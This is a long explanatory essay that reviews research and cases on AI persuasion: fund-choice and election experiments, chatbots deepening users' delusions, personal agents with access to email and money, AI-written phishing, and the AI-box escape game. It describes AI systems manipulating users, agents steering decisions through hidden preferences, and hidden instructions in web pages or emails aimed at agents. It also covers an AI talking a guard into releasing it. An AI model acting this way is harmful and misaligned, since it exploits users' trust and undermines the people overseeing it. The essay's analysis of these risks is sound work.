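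In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by more than 20 percentage points. One that promoted the worse fund lowered the share choosing the better fund by almost 30 points. Human advisers paid to promote a fund had significantly less influence.

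The chatbot was just as effective when Greubel and colleagues presented it as belonging to a bank and disclosed the bank's interest in the sale. Knowing who runs the assistant on a lender's website may therefore not protect a borrower. Warnings may not help much either. In *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, Requarth (2026) cites research in which people warned about a biased AI system were no better at avoiding its effects. In both the farming trial and the fund experiment, though, the AI system had a person's attention on a question they needed to answer anyway, which is hard to get with an unexpected message.

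### When chatbots reinforce delusions

The most extreme reports of AI influence concern people who develop delusions or whose existing delusions deepen. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged thousands of messages with an AI companion on the app Replika, which had encouraged him. The judge who sentenced him in 2023 accepted that he had become psychotic but concluded that his homicidal thoughts came before the psychosis.

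Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter with no history of mental illness, told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT and had come to believe he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical theory. He repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether the theory was real, and its replies reassured him. He began to recover after he described the theory to a different chatbot, whose reply was sceptical.

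Those 300 hours amount to about 14 hours a day, or 2,000 conversations of nine minutes, the average length in the largest persuasion study. There are two reasons to think exposure on this scale matters. A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, including any earlier agreement with a false idea. Someone who talks to a chatbot all day also has less time for people who might object. Brooks's recovery fits this second explanation, since it began with a second opinion.

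But long exposure and isolation can result from a delusion as well as cause it. People who are becoming ill may withdraw from their friends and turn to a chatbot to discuss ideas that nobody else wants to hear. Some cases will be coincidences. As an illustration, if 100 million people use a chatbot and 3 in every 10,000 would develop psychosis in a given year anyway, 30,000 users will become ill that year even if the chatbot has no effect. Many of them will have discussed their delusions with it.

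The best available figures on how common such problems are come from Anthropic and outside researchers' analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. According to BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags 'Disempowerment' Risks in Real-World AI Chats*, the researchers found signs of distorted beliefs about reality in 1 in 1,300 conversations (about 1,150) and signs of distorted actions in 1 in 6,000 (about 250). These are signs in a transcript, not diagnoses, so the rate of clinical delusions must be lower, perhaps far lower.

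A rate per conversation is also a poor measure of the risk to any one person. Someone who has three conversations a day has almost 1,100 a year. If the risk were the same in every conversation, about 57 per cent of such users would have at least one distorted conversation in a year. But a small number of people probably account for many of the cases. Madhyamam's *AI chatbots may influence beliefs and decisions of heavy users, warns Anthropic* reports that the problems were more likely in personal or emotionally sensitive matters, particularly when users repeatedly asked for guidance. The people affected initially rated these conversations positively, according to The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"*, so a company that relied on users' ratings would be slow to notice the problem.

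These cases show that a chatbot can contribute to a drastic change in what someone believes, without a profile of them and apparently without anyone intending it. They don't show that anyone could control the change, because nobody chose Brooks as a target or decided what he should believe, and vast numbers of other people used similar chatbots without anything comparable happening. A malicious persuader could look for vulnerable people and keep them talking, but a method that works on a few self-selected users may fail with a particular person.

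### Agents with access to email and money

A personal agent is an AI system that carries out tasks through a user's own accounts. OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse are examples. According to Fortune, Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects, even without being prompted.

An agent like this could combine all six kinds of access. It is in regular contact with its user, who must trust it somewhat for it to be useful. If it can send email from the user's account, it can write to other people as the user. If it searches the web and summarises the results, it affects what the user sees. If it can buy things, it has the power to act.

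There seems to be no published evidence that OpenAI, Meta or anyone else has used a personal agent to manipulate its user. Researchers also haven't measured how much such an agent's access would help with manipulation. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut and colleagues gave their chatbots only survey answers and summaries of earlier conversations, and they note that email archives, browsing history or calendar data might have different effects.

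The nearest evidence is Anthropic's trial, where an agent with a hidden preference influenced most of the small decisions in a job it was helping with. A shopping agent could do something similar without making any argument. Suppose a household spends £600 a month through an agent, and for half of that the agent picks brands that cost 4 per cent more because their makers pay its developer. The household loses £12 a month, or £144 a year, and may never notice. A million such households would lose £144 million a year. Each purchase is a trivial influence at most, and many wouldn't change anyone's beliefs.

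People other than the developer could also use the agent to persuade. A fraudster could hide instructions in a web page or an email, hoping that the agent will follow them when it reads the text. If that worked, the fraudster could exploit the trust that the agent had built up over months, without having spent any time with the target.

Users can limit an agent's access by connecting fewer accounts, or by making it ask before it spends money or sends a message. Asking permission stops the agent from acting alone, but protects less against bad advice. The analysts in Anthropic's trial made every final decision, but still usually chose the side the agent had been assigned by coin flip. A spending limit that the agent can't change, or a bank that rings the customer before a large transfer, doesn't rely on the user noticing that something is wrong.

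## Whether experimental results carry over to ordinary life

AI systems have beaten champion debaters and professional fundraisers in experiments, but so far there is little sign of comparable influence in ordinary life. Three essays from late 2026, by Tadepalli, Simon and Linch, try to explain the gap. Much of the explanation is that participants in experiments are already paying attention, which a persuader usually struggles to get people to do. This is reassuring about elections, but less so for a person who already pays attention to a persuader.

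### The missing influence

Tadepalli looked for signs of AI persuasion in the US midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts. Republicans spent about 90 per cent of that and lost badly. If the adverts had won voters over late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but in key races the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points.

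This is evidence against a very large effect but not against a small one. The polls were off by four points, for reasons that may have had nothing to do with AI, and an error that large would hide a half-point effect. Most of the money went on ordinary adverts made with AI, so the election hardly tested the long conversations that work well in experiments.

Tadepalli thinks covert foreign campaigns have done no better. OpenAI's first report on such campaigns described five operations that had used its models. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But OpenAI had caught these operations, and campaigns that attract no real readers may also be careless and easy to catch.

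Simon also expects AI's influence to stay limited, and thinks changing a view people already hold is even harder than getting their attention. Linch is less sure, and thinks people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity. Linch's idea of persuasion also includes building relationships, founding ideologies and making a subject awkward to raise. An AI system that won every 14-minute debate could still be poor at most of these.

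### Voters in three elections

Some experiments have more closely resembled real campaigns. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots on voters around national elections in the US, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers told the chatbot to be respectful, stick to facts and fit its arguments to the person's stated politics. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them.

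The conversations raised support for the chatbot's candidate by 2 or 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, as Vargiu and Nai (2025) explain in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study. The chatbots had a larger effect on opponents than on people who already supported their candidate. In *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, Bailey and Torres (2025) report that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris.

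The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where about 1,500 and 2,100 people took part, according to Scientific American. They were also larger in Massachusetts, where a chatbot moved opinion on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs by more than 10 points. This is probably because most Americans had spent years forming a view of Trump by late 2024, while few can have thought much about the law on psychedelics.

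For comparison, *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) cites research in which campaign adverts moved people's opinion of a candidate by 0.049 points on a five-point scale. That is about 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100, so the American chatbots had roughly twice the effect of an average advert. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different people in different years.

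### Chatbots against campaign adverts

Chen, Kalla and Le, researchers at Yale, compared chatbots and adverts directly in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which reports two experiments with 19,145 participants in total. In the first experiment, run in August 2025, some people watched a 30- to 60-second campaign video arguing that illegal immigrants should be able to pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. Others discussed the same policy with one of four AI models, and a control group watched an unrelated video.

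| Policy | Chatbot | Campaign advert |
|---|---|---|
| Lower college fees for illegal immigrants (arguing for) | +20.3 points | +13.5 points |
| $15 minimum wage (arguing against) | +13.6 points | +5.9 points |

The figures are percentage points added to the share of people who took the persuader's side. The second comparison is less reliable because a technical fault made the minimum-wage advert appear as a blank page. Chen and colleagues instead took the advert's effect from an earlier experiment, where it was 9.7 points, and reweighted it to match the new participants. Without the reweighting, the chatbots' lead would be about half as large.

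People also spent much more time with the chatbots. A typical chatbot wrote 614 words, which take two or three minutes to read, not counting the time spent typing replies. The researchers measured opinions only immediately afterwards, so the experiment can't show whether the longer contact had a more lasting effect.

In the second experiment, run in November 2025, newer models argued against whatever view the person already held. They persuaded between 12 and 19 of every 100 people, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most effective and Grok 4 the least.

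Both experiments also tested the instruction to rely on information, which had worked best in the levers study. It made no difference overall, though it seemed to help Claude and cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. A finding about how AI systems persuade may therefore fail to carry over from one model to another, even within experiments.

### Getting people to listen

People in these experiments are paid to talk to a chatbot. An earlier Yale study, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), tried to find out what happens when they aren't. The researchers bought adverts on Meta's platforms that invited people to chat with an AI system about politics. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations in which the person said anything.

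A second advert offered $1 for taking part. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (0.9 per cent) held a conversation in which they made at least two statements. A campaign in the 2026 midterms did slightly better by text message. According to Tadepalli, 1.7 per cent of the voters it targeted answered its chatbot, and between 10 and 20 per cent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. That is 17 to 34 of every 10,000 voters targeted.

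Chen and colleagues at Yale estimated that chatbots cost between $48 and $74 for each voter persuaded, compared with $100 for video adverts. Simon cites this estimate as a sign of how cheap persuasion has become. The comparison depends heavily on the researchers' assumption that a chatbot would be just as persuasive in ordinary life as in their experiment, but that an advert would keep only 1 per cent of its effect. They had asked 12 experts how much of an advert's effect would survive, and the lowest answer was 1 per cent and the median 14 per cent.

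With the median answer, 14 per cent, the result reverses. The adverts' lasting effect in the experiment was about 5 percentage points, and 14 per cent of that is 0.7. Showing an advert costs about 5 cents per person, so each voter persuaded would cost 0.05 ÷ 0.007, or about $7. The chatbot would then be roughly seven to ten times as expensive as the advert. The experts were guessing, and their answers ran from 1 to 60 per cent, so neither figure is reliable. But it is not clear that a campaign manager who kept buying video adverts in 2026 could have persuaded voters for less with a chatbot.

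### Rival messages, fading effects and votes

Experiments also differ from ordinary life in how much competition a persuader faces. In most experiments the control group hears nothing about the subject, so the persuader has no opponent. Vargiu and Nai point out that in a real campaign many opposing messages compete for attention, and people can ignore any of them. If both parties had equally good chatbots that reached the same voters, their effects might largely cancel out. The election study gave each person a chatbot from one side only, so it doesn't show what happens when a voter hears from both.

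The effects also fade. In the American election experiment, about a third of the change in candidate preference remained a month later. In the first of the earlier Yale experiments, a chatbot raised support for the immigration policy by about 13 percentage points, but after five weeks the effect had fallen to about 5 points, just under 40 per cent of its original size. Hackenburg and colleagues found that only about 15 per cent of the effect remained after ten months. A campaign can limit this loss by talking to people in the last week before a vote, but its rivals can do the same, and advertising costs more then.

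Even a lasting change in someone's views may not affect what they do. Suppose a Trump voter rates the two candidates on a scale from 0 (entirely for Trump) to 100 (entirely for Harris). If a chatbot moves this person from 15 to 19, they will still vote for Trump. Only people near the middle are likely to switch. Similarly, in the research that found adverts had a small effect on opinions of a candidate, the estimated effect on vote choice was 0.7 percentage points, which could have been due to chance.

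Slow adoption may also explain part of the gap. Models that are clearly more persuasive than skilled humans are recent, and an organisation that wants to use one has to choose it, write and test its instructions, find a way to contact people, and decide whether to risk embarrassment if voters find out. Only a few campaigns tried chatbot canvassing in 2026. Model refusals seem to have been a minor obstacle, at least on ordinary policy questions. In the 2026 Yale experiments, a model declined to argue its assigned side in only one of thousands of conversations.

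Unlike the others, this explanation will become less true every year. If it is the main reason for the gap, influence outside experiments should grow quickly as campaigns learn to use the tools, but growth should be much slower if the main reason is attention, because voters will have no more time than before.

### What a 5-point shift amounts to

Simple arithmetic shows how quickly these losses add up. Suppose a chatbot moves the people it talks to by 5 points, 3 per cent of the population hold the conversation, and 40 per cent of the effect lasts. The average change across the whole population is

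5 × 0.03 × 0.4 = 0.06 points

An effect that looks substantial in a journal article is now too small for any opinion poll to detect. The table shows how the effect changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Share who talk | Immediate shift | Share that lasts | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 3% | 5 points | 40% | 0.06 points |
| Only as many talk as answered the paid Meta advert | 0.9% | 5 points | 40% | 0.02 points |
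| The chatbot is as persuasive as those that beat the debaters | 3% | 13 points | 40% | 0.16 points |
| The same chatbot reaches half the population | 50% | 13 points | 40% | 2.6 points |

A much better persuader raises the average by a tenth of a point, while reaching half the population raises it by more than two points. A small average can still matter in a close race, since 0.06 per cent of 10 million votes is 6,000, but a campaign would need luck in where those votes fell.

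A company that runs a popular assistant could reach half the population without the difficulty an outsider would face, because people open the assistant themselves and ask it questions. The low response to the Yale adverts is therefore weak evidence of what such a company could do.

An AI system would probably change people's views only if it were meant to. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, models told to argue for a side shifted people's views, while models that just discussed the topic informatively had no detectable effect. The estimate for the informative models was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter. So ordinary chatbot use may change political opinion very little, because most chatbots aren't set up to persuade.

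A company that wanted to push a candidate could do so subtly. The psychologist Jacob Teeny gives an example in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Someone asks a chatbot about dinner, and it replies that the dish is Kamala Harris's favourite. Such a remark must be far weaker than a six-minute argument, but it could reach many people who would never agree to discuss an election with a chatbot.

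### What the experiments may miss

Experiments may also understate the danger. Ethical studies can't include the kind of lies that Linch thinks made the Zurich experiment on Reddit more realistic. No experimenter has spent months building a person's attachment to a chatbot and then exploited it.

This objection is strongest where manipulation depends on trust or a false identity, as in fraud, and weaker for political opinion. In the expert comparison, inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, so permission to lie might not make an argument about taxes much more persuasive. In Kalla's experiment, eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot barely changed people's opinions.

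Another reply is that successful manipulation may leave no trace. A person persuaded of an idea may believe they thought of it themselves, as many of the analysts in Anthropic's trial did. OpenAI's reports can cover only the operations it detects on its own service, so they would miss a competent group running an open model on its own computers.

The lack of visible influence is good evidence against mass persuasion with large effects, but almost no evidence about influence on chosen individuals. Manipulation that moved a tenth of the electorate would show up in election results even if nobody noticed the method. An effect on 0.06 per cent of the electorate would not show up there, and neither would the careful manipulation of a few hundred officials or widows.

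Published tests also lag behind the models. In December 2024, the Yale researchers found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about as persuasive as a video of a teacher speaking about his students. Eight months later, they found that newer models were clearly more persuasive than a campaign advert, but that result did not appear until March 2026. Better models may not explain all of the change, because the later chatbots also wrote more than twice as many words. Still, anyone who relied on the first study in 2026 would have underestimated the models available by then.

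The lag matters less for mass persuasion than it might seem. Better models produce larger shifts, but doubling the shift in the example from 5 points to 10 would raise the population average only from 0.06 points to 0.12. A new model would raise the average more if it were better at making people want to talk to it, which none of these experiments measured.

### Fraud against one person

The figure of 0.06 points is a population average, so it is a poor guide to the effect on one person whom a persuader has decided to pursue. It is so small mostly because it includes the 97 per cent of people who never join the conversation. For someone who does join, the expected lasting change is 5 × 0.4, or 2 points, which is 33 times the population average. That is still an average, and a particular person might not move at all or might move by 40 points.

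A determined persuader can also overcome the other obstacles. An effect that fades in a month lasts long enough for a fraudster who needs only an hour, or who will contact the victim again the next day. A victim who has promised not to tell anyone won't hear rival messages. A fraudster who hopes to take £8,000 can justify spending an afternoon on one victim, whereas a campaign that pays $2.64 per conversation can't do that for every voter.

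The clearest evidence comes from phishing, in which a fraudster sends a message to trick someone into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. In 2024, Fred Heiding, Simon Lermen and colleagues tested phishing emails on 101 volunteers. One group received emails that an AI system had written using information it found about each person on the web, and 54 per cent clicked on the link. Emails by human experts did equally well, and AI-written emails that a human had checked and improved reached 56 per cent. Among people sent an ordinary phishing email that wasn't aimed at them, 12 per cent clicked.

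On the face of it, tailoring made the emails four and a half times as effective, while in the levers study a profile made political conversations about 5 per cent more persuasive. It makes sense that tailoring would help the emails more, because true details help make a lie believable.

The size of the difference is much less certain. Each group had about 25 people, so although the observed rates were 12 and 54 per cent, the true gap could plausibly be as small as 20 percentage points or as large as 65. The tailored emails were also new and carefully written, while the others were standard phishing messages, so some of the gap may be due to better writing. To separate the effect of the writing from that of the personal details, the researchers would have needed a group that received equally polished emails without personal details.

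In a 2025 test, Reuters reporters worked with Heiding to send phishing emails written by popular chatbots to 108 older volunteers, without researching each person. About 11 per cent clicked, close to the rate for the ordinary phishing emails in the earlier experiment. The two tests used different people and emails, so the comparison only hints that the personal details explain much of the personalised emails' success there.

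Click rates also don't show how many people would go on to give a fraudster a password or a payment. Clicking on a link takes only a second, and many people do it out of curiosity. The rates do show that an AI system can get a person's attention with little effort, which is hard to do with political chatbots.

Some experimental results do carry over to ordinary life. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup transferred about $25 million to fraudsters. The employee had been suspicious of an email about a secret transaction, but then joined a video call with AI-generated imitations of the company's chief financial officer and several colleagues. As with the father and the faked call from his daughter, the fraudsters had to change only a belief about the facts. They needed to know who the managers were and what they looked and sounded like, and to get the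 employee onto a call.

One success on this scale can't show how often the method works. Arup's loss became news because the transfer went through, and companies rarely announce calls where someone became suspicious and hung up.

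## Whether anyone could be made to do anything

The fraudsters who robbed Arup deceived an employee who was already willing to follow the finance chief's orders. Arbitrary influence, the power to make anyone do anything, would not need such willingness. No human or AI system has shown that it has this power. Some people expect a sufficiently intelligent system to gain it because the brain is a physical thing that changes in response to what a person sees and hears, but there are good reasons to doubt this. It is much more likely that AI systems will become better persuaders than any human, which could give them or their owners great power without giving them control over everybody.

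### The argument from brain states

The argument for arbitrary influence has five premises:

1. For every act that a person's body can perform, some state of their brain would produce it.
2. Some series of sights and sounds would bring their brain into that state from its present one.
3. A persuader can work out what that series is.
4. It can learn enough about this particular person to do so.
5. It can deliver the series through words, sound or images.

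The conclusion depends on all five premises. Someone who thinks each premise is 80 per cent likely to be true, assuming the earlier ones are, should think the conclusion is about 33 per cent likely (0.8⁵).

For any simple movement, there is almost certainly a brain state that would produce it, since arms move when the brain sends the right signals. Researchers have started and stopped seizures in rats by making certain neurons sensitive to light and then shining a light on the exposed brain. But a seizure is a crude breakdown of normal activity, and producing one is probably far easier than making an animal walk across a room and pick something up.

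Acts that depend on what a person knows are harder to induce. To poison her son knowingly, a mother must recognise him, understand what the poison will do, and be willing to go ahead. A few parents have killed their children knowingly, so such brain states exist. But they may differ from the state of a typical mother's brain in many ways that took years to develop.

Even if a brain state is possible, conversation and other sights and sounds may not be able to produce it. Similarly, a chessboard has room for a white pawn on White's back row, but no legal sequence of moves can put one there. The researchers who triggered seizures in rats didn't have to rely on the animals' sight or hearing.

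History gives some support to the idea that the right input could make anyone do anything. Ordinary people have joined massacres after hearing nothing more unusual than speeches, orders and threats. But other people heard the same speeches and refused, so although some people could be made to take part in those circumstances, it doesn't follow that everyone could.

### Caplan's ten words

The economist Bryan Caplan rejects the idea that anyone could be talked into anything. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that not even the greatest intelligence in the universe could find ten words that would make him kill himself.

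Caplan offered little argument for this, but the difficulty of finding such words supports him. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, there are about 10⁴³ possible sequences of ten. Nearly all are nonsense, and nobody knows how to tell which of the others, if any, would have a drastic effect on a particular person. A persuader can't find out by trying them all, because the target would remember earlier attempts and, after a few strange messages, become suspicious or stop reading.

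AI models are much easier to attack in this way than people are. Someone with a copy of a model can do two things nobody can do with a person. They can calculate which small change to an input will alter the output most, and they can restart the model from exactly the same state as often as they like.

Ten words can still have a large effect. A parent who hears "Your daughter has had an accident. Come to the hospital" will immediately walk out of a job interview. The message works because the parent already loves the daughter, and it wouldn't work on a stranger. Caplan's claim is much less likely to be wrong because he chose an act that he has overwhelming reason to refuse.

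Ten words is also a very tight limit. At an ordinary speaking speed of 150 words a minute, someone who listens to a chatbot for ten minutes a day hears more than half a million words a year. Even if Caplan is right about ten words, he may be wrong about what a year of conversation could do to some people.

### Images that fool machines

A persuader that can't experiment on its target might practise on a machine instead. Research on images has tested whether this works. Barely noticeable changes to a picture can make an image-recognition model mistake a vase for a cat. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* examined whether such changes also affect people.

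In the experiments, as Google DeepMind (2024) describes them, people saw two altered copies of the same picture. For example, a picture of a vase might be altered so that a model classified one copy as a cat and the other as a truck. The researchers then asked which copy was more cat-like. Neither looked anything like a cat, and people typically felt that they were choosing arbitrarily, but they chose the copy the model classified as a cat more often.

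An input designed to fool a machine can also have some effect on a human, but the effect was far weaker than on machines. It swayed people's answers in a forced choice they didn't care about, and they could still see clearly that they were looking at a vase. Such a trivial influence gives little reason to expect that a picture could make someone hand over a password.

### What ten minutes of speech can carry

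Even a persuader that knew exactly which brain state it wanted would have to produce it through a channel that carries little information per second. For CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* (2019), researchers recorded ten native speakers of each of 17 languages reading short texts aloud. Some languages were spoken much faster than others, but the faster ones conveyed less information per syllable, and all 17 conveyed roughly 39 bits per second. A bit is the information needed to decide between two equally likely options.

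In ten minutes, speech therefore carries about

39 × 600 = 23,400 bits

which is about 3 kilobytes, less than a small photograph on a web page. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Specifying just one bit for each of them at this rate would take about 70 years of non-stop talking, and a full description of a brain state would need far more than one bit per neuron.

The persuader also learns about the target slowly. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour conveys only about 10 bits per second. At that rate, ten minutes of someone's behaviour would reveal about 6,000 bits. A persuader with a camera or a heart-rate sensor could learn more, because the estimate counts only differences that matter to the task. In typing, for example, it counts which key someone presses but not how hard they press it.

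Video can deliver far more raw information than speech. But if behaviour reflects only about 10 bits per second, most of what reaches the eyes can't have a separate effect on what the person does.

The best reply is that a persuader doesn't need to specify a whole brain state. Signing a contract is a yes-or-no decision, and 23,400 bits is more than enough to state an excellent argument for signing. The message about the daughter's accident takes about four seconds to say and carries roughly 156 bits, yet it changes the parent's whole day.

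Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, a paper on connecting brains to computers, explains how a little information can have a large effect. A short sentence relies on a large amount of knowledge that the speaker and listener share. Once a person has decided on an action, their body also handles the details. A parent who decides to drive somewhere doesn't need to be told how to stand up, open the door and start the car.

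This reply is right, but it supports the case for strong influence more than the case for arbitrary influence. A few words can have a large effect because the listener understands them and cares about what they mean. That understanding also lets the listener object, or ring the hospital to check. The narrow channel makes it implausible that a persuader could rewrite someone's brain by talking, but it doesn't prevent them from steering a decision the person might have made anyway.

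### Steering players in simple games

An early test of such steering comes from Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. They trained AI systems to influence people's choices in three simple games, in three steps:

1. They recorded hundreds of people playing the game normally, and trained a neural network to predict each player's next choice.
2. They trained a second system, the adversary, to steer the first network towards a chosen result. It could practise far more often than would have been possible with real people.
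3. They tested the adversary on new players.

In the first game, players chose between two squares 100 times and won a cent whenever a smiling face appeared. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so neither was better overall. To get players to prefer one square, it placed the other square's rewards in rounds when the player was unlikely to choose it. Players who tried that other square mostly won nothing and went back to the first.

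In the second, players had to press a key when they saw one shape and hold back when a rarer one appeared. The adversary ordered the shapes to cause as many mistakes as possible, without seeing how each player was doing.

The third was a ten-round trust game. In each round, the player received 20 units of money and could invest some with a partner. The researchers tripled the investment, and the partner decided how much to pay back. An adversary playing for its own profit repaid generously at first to win the player's trust, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round.

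| Game | Players whose choices trained the first network | New players tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares | 484 | 157 | They chose the adversary's square 70% of the time (50% would show no preference) |
| Pressing a key | 770 | 139 | They made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random |
| Trust | 232 | 209 | The adversary earned more than a partner that repaid at random |

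The researchers also trained a version to equalize both sides' earnings in the trust game. With another 155 players, it produced a smaller earnings gap than random repayment did. The same method can therefore be used for or against the player's interests.

The game with the squares shows that a person can be steered with very little information. After each choice, the player saw a happy or a sad face, so the adversary sent at most 100 bits over the whole game, an amount speech carries in under three seconds. The adversary also had no profile of the player. It relied on what it had learned from earlier players and on this player's choices so far.

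### Why the games don't show general control

Players had no reason to prefer one square to the other, and only a few cents were at stake. Someone deciding whether to betray an employer already has strong reasons to choose one way. The adversary also decided what happened after every choice. Few persuaders have that much control outside a game, although an app that hands out points or "likes" comes closer than most.

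The method also needs records of hundreds of people facing the same decision many times. A shopping website has such records for small purchases. Nobody has them for decisions such as whether to sell a house or help an AI system escape, which most people face rarely or never.

The adversary's skill also transferred poorly. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another version to steer a standard learning algorithm instead of a network that imitated people. When they tested it on that network, it got its chosen square only 58 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the version trained on the network. An adversary that has learned to exploit one kind of decision-maker may therefore do little better than chance with another.

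Even within the game, a much simpler method did equally well. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* announced a competition to steer people in the same game, and 3,521 people played. In *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe their winning method, based on the idea that people like patterns. It placed rewards on one square at regular intervals and stopped the pattern if the player tried the other square.

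Players chose the favoured square 69.8 per cent of the time, almost exactly the rate that Dezfouli and colleagues' system achieved with different players. A method based on one idea about psychology apparently worked as well as a neural network trained on 484 people. Perhaps no method could do much better in this game, since the rules force the persuader to reward both squares equally.

The steering cost players very little. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly found 28 rewards on average, while the rest found 24.6, a difference worth about 3 cents. Nobody knows how many would have followed the pattern if doing so had cost them thousands of pounds.

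Players also differed greatly, with some choosing the favoured square almost every time and others showing hardly any preference. George, Iyer and colleagues analysed two similar games in *Attractor Inversion* and classed 36 per cent of players as resistant. They could partly predict who would be susceptible from how people behaved before the steering began. The correlation was 0.60 in size, so this earlier behaviour explained about 36 per cent of the variation in susceptibility. Such predictions would help a persuader that can choose its targets, but not one that has to influence a particular person who is resistant.

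### Predicting a particular brain

To control a specific person completely, a persuader might have to predict how that person's brain would respond to each possible input. This may be impossible because tiny errors could grow until they make the prediction useless, as they do when forecasting the weather a year ahead.

Suppose the error in a prediction of someone's brain doubles every second, and starts at one millionth of the size that would make the prediction useless. The prediction fails after about 20 seconds, because 2²⁰ is about a million. Measuring the brain a thousand times more accurately would add only about 10 seconds. The one-second doubling time is invented, but with any fixed doubling time, a thousandfold improvement in accuracy extends the prediction by only about ten doublings.

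A persuader can partly avoid this problem by watching the person and adjusting, just as a driver can keep a car on the road without predicting every gust of wind. People are also broadly predictable, even if their neurons are chaotic. Almost anyone will leave a burning building, for example. Unpredictability is therefore a strong reason to doubt that a sound could control someone's exact movements, but a weaker reason to doubt that they could be persuaded over several weeks.

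An AI system could also test messages on a simulation of the person, but even with a perfect brain scan, running the simulation once might take an impractical amount of computing power, and comparing a million messages would take a million runs. The simulations that researchers have built from interviews need much less computing power because they imitate only what a person says, but they still get many survey answers wrong.

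Differences between individuals make all of this harder. Jiang considers using electrodes to copy a pianist's skill into someone else's brain. The copied activity would have to match the second person's hands, muscles, senses and past experience. If direct stimulation faces this problem, a series of words that triggers a precise action in one person is unlikely to work on another, and the persuader would have to start its search again with each target.

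People seem to be more alike in how they respond to ordinary persuasion. In the levers study, the same political arguments worked about as well without a profile as with one. This makes it easier to influence many people slightly, but it doesn't help with anyone unmoved by what works on others.

### The limits of hypnosis

Hypnosis is the closest thing in everyday experience to control through words. By most accounts, it works only on suggestible people who are willing to take part, usually in a calm setting. Hypnotists reportedly can't get people to harm themselves or others against their will. Some sceptics think hypnosis isn't a special state, and that people on a stage just go along with what the hypnotist asks.

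Human hypnotists may know only a few rough rules, and an AI system with data on millions of people might find much better ones. But there is no evidence that such rules exist, and unwilling people may be much harder to influence than willing ones.

### The AI-box experiments

In debates about dangerous AI, people sometimes propose keeping a powerful system "in a box", meaning a computer whose only connection to the outside world is a text conversation with a human guard. In 2002, the writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky began testing this idea in a role-playing game, in which he played the AI system and a volunteer played the guard. They typed to each other for at least two hours. The guard had to keep reading but could always refuse to open the box, and Yudkowsky wasn't allowed to offer real money.

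The first two guards had said beforehand that nothing would persuade them, and both let Yudkowsky out. He later played three more games for larger sums, winning one and losing two. The transcripts remain secret.

People who worry about AI persuasion take these results to show that confidence is a poor defence. If a human can talk someone out of a firm decision in two hours by text alone, a more intelligent system should do better. The results do count against the claim that no guard would ever give in.

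Sceptics reply that the guards knew they were talking to a person and that opening the box would do no harm. A guard might have given in because the argument was clever, or because losing would make others take the danger seriously. Without the transcripts, nobody can tell whether these reasons mattered. Five games are also too few to estimate a success rate, since three wins are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent.

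Real prisons hold many persuasive people who badly want to leave, and very few talk their way out. But in 2015, two murderers escaped from a prison in New York State using tools that an employee had smuggled in for them. She had got to know them by working with them in the prison's tailor shop, a kind of access that Yudkowsky didn't have.

Prisons also don't rely on willpower alone, since a guard who gives in still has to get past locked doors, cameras and colleagues. The AI-box game tested an arrangement that a careful company would avoid, in which one person could open the box alone. The game also assumed that the AI was boxed, but companies now connect many AI systems to the web and to people's email.

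### Combining the best human persuaders

The argument for total control fails, but AI systems could still be much more persuasive than humans. One reason is that different people fall for different persuaders. A preacher may win over someone who would laugh at a salesman, and the reverse may be true of someone else. An AI system that could imitate all the best persuaders, and choose the right one for each target, might succeed with most people even though no single human could.

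How well this works depends on how much the persuaders' audiences overlap. Suppose 20 great persuaders can each win over 5 per cent of the population to some demanding cause. If their audiences are independent, 64 per cent of people could be won over by at least one of them (1 − 0.95²⁰). If they all appeal to the same unusually receptive people, the figure stays at 5 per cent. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, but nobody has measured it.

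The system would also have to pick the right approach early, because a person who has already rejected a religious appeal, a sales pitch and an offer of friendship in the same chat is unlikely to trust the next attempt. Information about the target would therefore be more useful here than it has been in political experiments.

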